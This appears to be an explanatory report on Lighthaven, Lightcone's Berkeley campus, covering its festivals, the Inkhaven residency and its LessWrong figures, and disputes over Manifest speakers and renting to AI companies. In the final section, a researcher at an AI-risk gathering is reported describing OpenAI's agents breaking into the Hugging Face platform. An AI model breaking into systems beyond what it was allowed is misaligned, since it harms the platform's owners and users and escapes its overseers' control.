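Outside organizations run almost all of the events at Lighthaven, and Lightcone provides the space and some help with operations. In 2025, the venue's busiest year up to then, Lightcone organized only two events itself: LessOnline, a weekend festival for bloggers, and Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency. So when someone objects to a speaker at Lighthaven, the invitation usually came from a customer.

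### Manifest and LessOnline

The best-known outside event is Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as estimates of how likely those events are. The festival grew out of a visit to the campus by Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, a company whose users bet with play money. Manifold held the first Manifest on September 22–24, 2023, a week before Lightcone announced that the campus was open for bookings. Chen ran the 2024 festival with Saul Munn, Rachel Weinberg and others, according to a newsletter from Kalshi (2024), a company that runs real-money prediction markets. The newsletter attributed much of the festival's charm to the venue, which it described as "more like someone's kitchen, living room, and backyard than a conference center".

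Lightcone's staff liked the first Manifest partly because it was not too serious. When Manifold proposed coming back in 2024, Lightcone decided to hold its own festival, LessOnline, the weekend before. The staff wanted it to be more than a LessWrong conference. They thought of it as a family reunion for the blogs that were around when LessWrong began, including economics, science and New Atheist blogs, and whatever had since grown out of them. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software, and the economist Scott Sumner have attended, as have LessWrong's best-known writers.

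Anyone with a ticket can add a session to a shared schedule. Pace recommends memo sessions, where a small group reads a short essay on the spot and then questions its author. He thinks they work best when some participants are sure to disagree with the essay.

In 2024 a LessOnline ticket cost $400 minus the buyer's LessWrong karma in cents, according to Ben Pace's *LessOnline Festival Updates Thread*. Users earn karma from other readers' votes, so someone with 5,000 points saved $50. By 2026 a ticket cost $550, rising to $675 in April.

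The first LessOnline barely broke even, which Habryka puts down to basic mistakes. The second, in 2025, drew more than 600 people and made $50,000 to $100,000, or very roughly $80 to $165 per person. It also took about half as much of the core team's time as the first. The 360 people who filled in the feedback form, at most 60% of attendees, gave the festival an average of 8.5 out of 10 and the venue 9.1. The venue score was a little below the 9.4 average Lightcone had reported a year earlier, but this was the largest event the campus had ever held.

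The two festivals are still held close together. In 2026, LessOnline ran on June 5–7 and Manifest on June 12–14, with a looser Summer Camp of workshops, games and campfires in between. A ticket for all ten days started at $1,250. Expected attendance at Manifest was 500 to 650 people (Manifest, 2026), about the same as the 500 to 700 that Manifold aimed for in 2024.

Manifest's program extends beyond prediction markets. Talks in 2025 included "Reversible Cryopreservation", "Life as a Professional Gambler" and "How to be Hot". Visitors to the conference's website could bet on whether advertised guests would attend. The market on the statistician Nate Silver stood at 100%, and the one on the author Michael Lewis at 0%.

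By 2026 prediction markets had become a big business, and some early enthusiasts had mixed feelings about it. *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They're Not Happy About It*, a magazine report from that year's festival, describes forecasters who feared that sports betting could bring down the whole industry. When the reporter mentioned Kalshi's much-discussed new advertisement with the actor Timothée Chalamet, most people stared blankly.

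### Other people's conferences

Most of the other events are about AI. The LessWrong page on *Lighthaven* lists posts about EAGxBerkeley, a regional effective altruism conference, and ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment. The Progress Conference brings together people who study how science, technology and industry advance. SPARC is a summer program for talented high school students, and Vitalist Bay was a gathering for people who want to extend human life.

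The Curve is an annual meeting where AI researchers and company executives mix with safety activists, politicians and journalists. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) describes a "quirky and homey" Berkeley venue with a kitchen full of free snacks, protein powder and Soylent. The few hundred guests were warm and chatty, but Pariser sensed "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath.

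In November 2025 the research group Eleos held its first conference at Lighthaven on whether AI systems could be conscious and what people would owe them if they were. Transformer's *The very hard problem of AI consciousness* called the venue a "rationalist-owned Berkeley campus". Platformer's *Inside the debate over AI consciousness* described its atmosphere as "somewhere between a WeWork and the Shire".

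Habryka guesses that about 1%, or ten, of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area in 2025 took place at Lighthaven events. Nobody can check the number, but it suggests he is content for most of what happens on the campus to be ordinary as long as a few meetings matter a great deal.

### Inkhaven

In November 2025, 41 writers came to Lighthaven for Inkhaven, each committed to publishing a blog post every day of the month. Habryka considers it the first program that really benefited from Lightcone having both a publishing platform and a campus.

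Inkhaven brought in $2,000 to $4,000 per resident, about half of whom needed financial help, and about $75,000 from sponsors, for a total of $157,000 to $239,000. By comparison, Lighthaven earned about $290,000 in an average month of 2025 without MATS. Habryka estimates that Inkhaven cost Lightcone about $50,000 overall, mainly because Lightcone could not rent the campus to anyone else. Lightcone did fit in one large outside conference, probably the one on AI consciousness.

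The $50,000 therefore includes income that Lightcone gave up. Habryka does not say whether the profit he reports for LessOnline also accounts for forgone income. If it doesn't, comparing the two makes the festival look better than it should relative to the residency, since an outside customer would presumably have paid well for a weekend in June.

The residents had a large effect on LessWrong that month:

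| LessWrong posts, November 2025 | Inkhaven writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 212 | 536 |
| Average karma | 50 | 27.8 |
| Posts in the month's top 20 | 11 | 9 |

About 5.2% of the Inkhaven posts reached the top 20, compared with 1.7% of the rest, which makes them about three times as likely to do so. Habryka takes the last row to mean that they were about twice as likely.

But these figures don't measure how much the residency improved anyone's writing. People who will pay to spend a month blogging are likely to be better at it than the average LessWrong user, and some of them would have posted in November anyway. They also probably chose which posts to put on the site, favoring the ones its readers were most likely to enjoy. If all 41 residents kept to the rule, they wrote 30 posts each, or 1,230 in total, and put about one in six on LessWrong.

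The votes may not have been independent either. The residents lived and worked alongside each other and Lightcone's staff, many of whom could vote on LessWrong. The average gap was 22 points, so a couple of dozen votes from new friends could have produced it. A fairer test would compare the same writers' posts from before, during and some months after the residency, or compare the residents with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

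There is some evidence that Inkhaven affected LessWrong as a whole. One reader wrote that the site had felt rather "corporate" in September and had become much more lively since Inkhaven started, with the interesting discussions moving from short notes back to full posts. The same reader admitted reading fewer of the November posts. More posts on more subjects would make almost any forum livelier for a month, and this may be worth $50,000 to a site that had been getting dull, even if nobody learned to write better.

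### The people who stay

Habryka hopes some of the people who come to the campus for programs like this will settle there. In late 2024, Lightcone was permanently supporting six people: John Wentworth, David Lorell, Adam Scholl, Aysja Johnson, Gene Smith and Ben Korpan. Wentworth is an independent AI alignment researcher.

Habryka also wanted the campus to house a research institute. His model was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University center where philosophers and scientists studied broad questions about humanity's long-term prospects. It closed in 2024, after the university had stopped it from hiring and raising money. Habryka considers FHI one of the best intellectual institutions in history, and many of the ideas behind his own plans came from there. He thought its closure left nowhere for people to do such open-ended research together with proper support. He began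 calling his proposed replacement, half in jest, an "FHI of the West".

The FTX estate's lawsuit hindered plans for the institute because it made Lightcone a poor legal host for new projects. After the case ended, Lightcone told donors that Habryka hoped to return to the idea. He had first considered setting up the institute all at once but now preferred to let it grow slowly, either under Lightcone or with its support.

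A year later, his top projects for 2026 were AI tools for LessWrong, ways to help newly rich AI company employees give their money away, and more public communication about AI risk. The institute was not among them. Money was short when he chose these projects, and supporting permanent researchers is expensive. Unlike visiting fellowships, which pay rent, resident researchers usually need someone else to pay it for them.

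### The speakers at Manifest

In June 2024, soon after the second Manifest, the Guardian reported that the festival's speakers had included people linked to eugenics and scientific racism. The article also covered the FTX estate's claim against Lightcone, so it associated the venue with the guest list more closely than it would have an ordinary hotel.

Chen replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that most of the guests and sessions were not controversial. An attendee had written there that they mostly enjoyed the ten days in Berkeley but found a good deal of provocative talk about subjects such as eugenics at Manifest, and less at LessOnline. Both accounts can be right, since Chen was describing the program and the attendee the conversations around it. A few well-known guests can attract others who want to discuss the same subjects, and the organizers will not hear most of those conversations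 on a campus full of secluded places to sit.

Other people loved the festival. Manifest's organizers quote the blogger TracingWoodgrains, who had often sat in quiet corners at gatherings "wondering if they're worth the effort" and had not felt that way there. Another attendee thought it might be the best conference they had ever been to. The organizers chose these quotations to sell tickets, so they leave out anyone who had a bad time. High ratings have a similar problem, because people put off by the guest list probably did not buy a ticket. The organizers' plans for 2026 included "well-curated attendees" and "clear community guidelines", which they listed among the things past attendees valued most.

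Lightcone did not choose Manifest's speakers, but it helps to bring them an audience. It scheduled its own festival, LessOnline, for the weekend before Manifest, and the two now share a discounted ticket. Someone who buys it to see a favorite blogger at LessOnline is also paying for Manifest. Lightcone's policy of trading with people of any worldview is reasonable for a landlord, and few people would hold a hotel responsible for every speaker in its ballroom, but Lightcone is more involved with Manifest than a landlord would be.

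### Sam Altman and the price of a booking

The other main dispute concerns customers from AI companies. It began on November 2, 2025, when Samin (2025), then at Inkhaven, complained in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Samin did not name the event, but it was probably the Progress Conference, where the economist Tyler Cowen had interviewed Altman on stage in October.

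His larger complaint was about what Lightcone might do next. He said Habryka had told him that AI companies could rent the campus, perhaps at a higher price, even to recruit people to make their systems more powerful. Many donors had paid to keep Lighthaven open because they believed such work could kill everyone. Samin knew people who regretted their donations after hearing about the policy, though in the discussion he put the number at two. He compared the campus to a very nice Marriott, and said he would not donate to a Marriott just because it sometimes hosted a good conference.

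Habryka replied under the post, now titled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, that this was technically true but that everything depended on the size of the extra charge. He suggested three or four times the usual cost of such an event, "or maybe even more". He argued that at a high enough price the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained, so even people who oppose AI companies on principle should want Lightcone to take the money.

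A commenter pointed out that a company willing to pay the price presumably expects to come out ahead. Habryka could be right only if the company misjudged what the event was worth. The commenter suggested charging more than the booking was worth to the company. Habryka said his policy did not rule that out, but he suspected there were prices both sides would accept.

He could make the better argument that the deal can do good even if the company also gains from it. Suppose the company gains $50,000 from an event after paying for it, and Lightcone is left with $100,000 to spend on reducing the risks from AI. Someone who trusts Lightcone to spend money well could approve of that trade, unless a recruiting event does far more damage than its value to the company suggests. Samin and the donors he spoke to evidently think it might.

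The size of the charge is also less clear than Habryka suggested. He said it might cover a large part of Lightcone's operating costs for many months. At four times the venue's opening rates, a two-day conference for 100 people would cost $80,000 to $200,000, while Lighthaven alone cost about $300,000 a month in 2025. To cover as much as Habryka described, Lightcone would have to charge much more than four times its normal price or rent out the campus for much longer than a weekend.

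Refusing these bookings would not keep AI companies off the campus. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic spoke at Manifest in 2025 about how AI is changing hiring in the technology industry, and the festival invites its sponsors to recruit there. In 2026, Manifest opened the campus to the public for a free career fair. A donor who wants AI companies to gain nothing from Lighthaven would need Lightcone to control its customers' guest lists as well as its own bookings.

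Lightcone has some influence over who attends events that others run at Lighthaven, at least when it considers someone a problem. Samin later said that Lightcone had banned him from the campus and put him on a list that it shares with event organizers. He could see why Lightcone might keep him out of its own events, but thought it strange to extend the ban to other people's when a prominent campaigner for faster AI development could still attend.

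Much of the post was about a private conversation whose contents Samin thought Habryka should have promised not to use against a third party. Habryka called many of the post's claims false and believed Samin had written it in retaliation for that disagreement. LessWrong readers voted the post down, and at one point its score was −60. Habryka did, however, confirm the part about AI companies.

### An evening with the worried

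The campus also hosts people who want to stop those companies. One Monday in September 2026, Thornton went there for a gathering of people who feared that AI would kill them. Posters around the buildings advertised a march from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and then City Hall to demand a pause in AI development.

Thornton was struck by how fond the speakers seemed of AI, even though they feared it. Many guests made their living from AI in some way, and the panelists talked about it "like it's their cute toddler". When a researcher described how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, he sounded to Thornton like a parent secretly rather pleased with a naughty child. The moderator repeatedly said there were 500 people in the audience, but Thornton estimated about 70.

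Later the moderator asked anyone who doubted that AI threatened human existence to raise a hand. Thornton's friend did, and Thornton joined in. One of the panelists then led them to a wood-paneled room with a round couch in the corner. Thornton thought this was a way to remove the skeptics before they could complicate the story. The organizers may just have wanted to talk to them, since Lighthaven's side rooms, with their couches, are meant for serious conversations.
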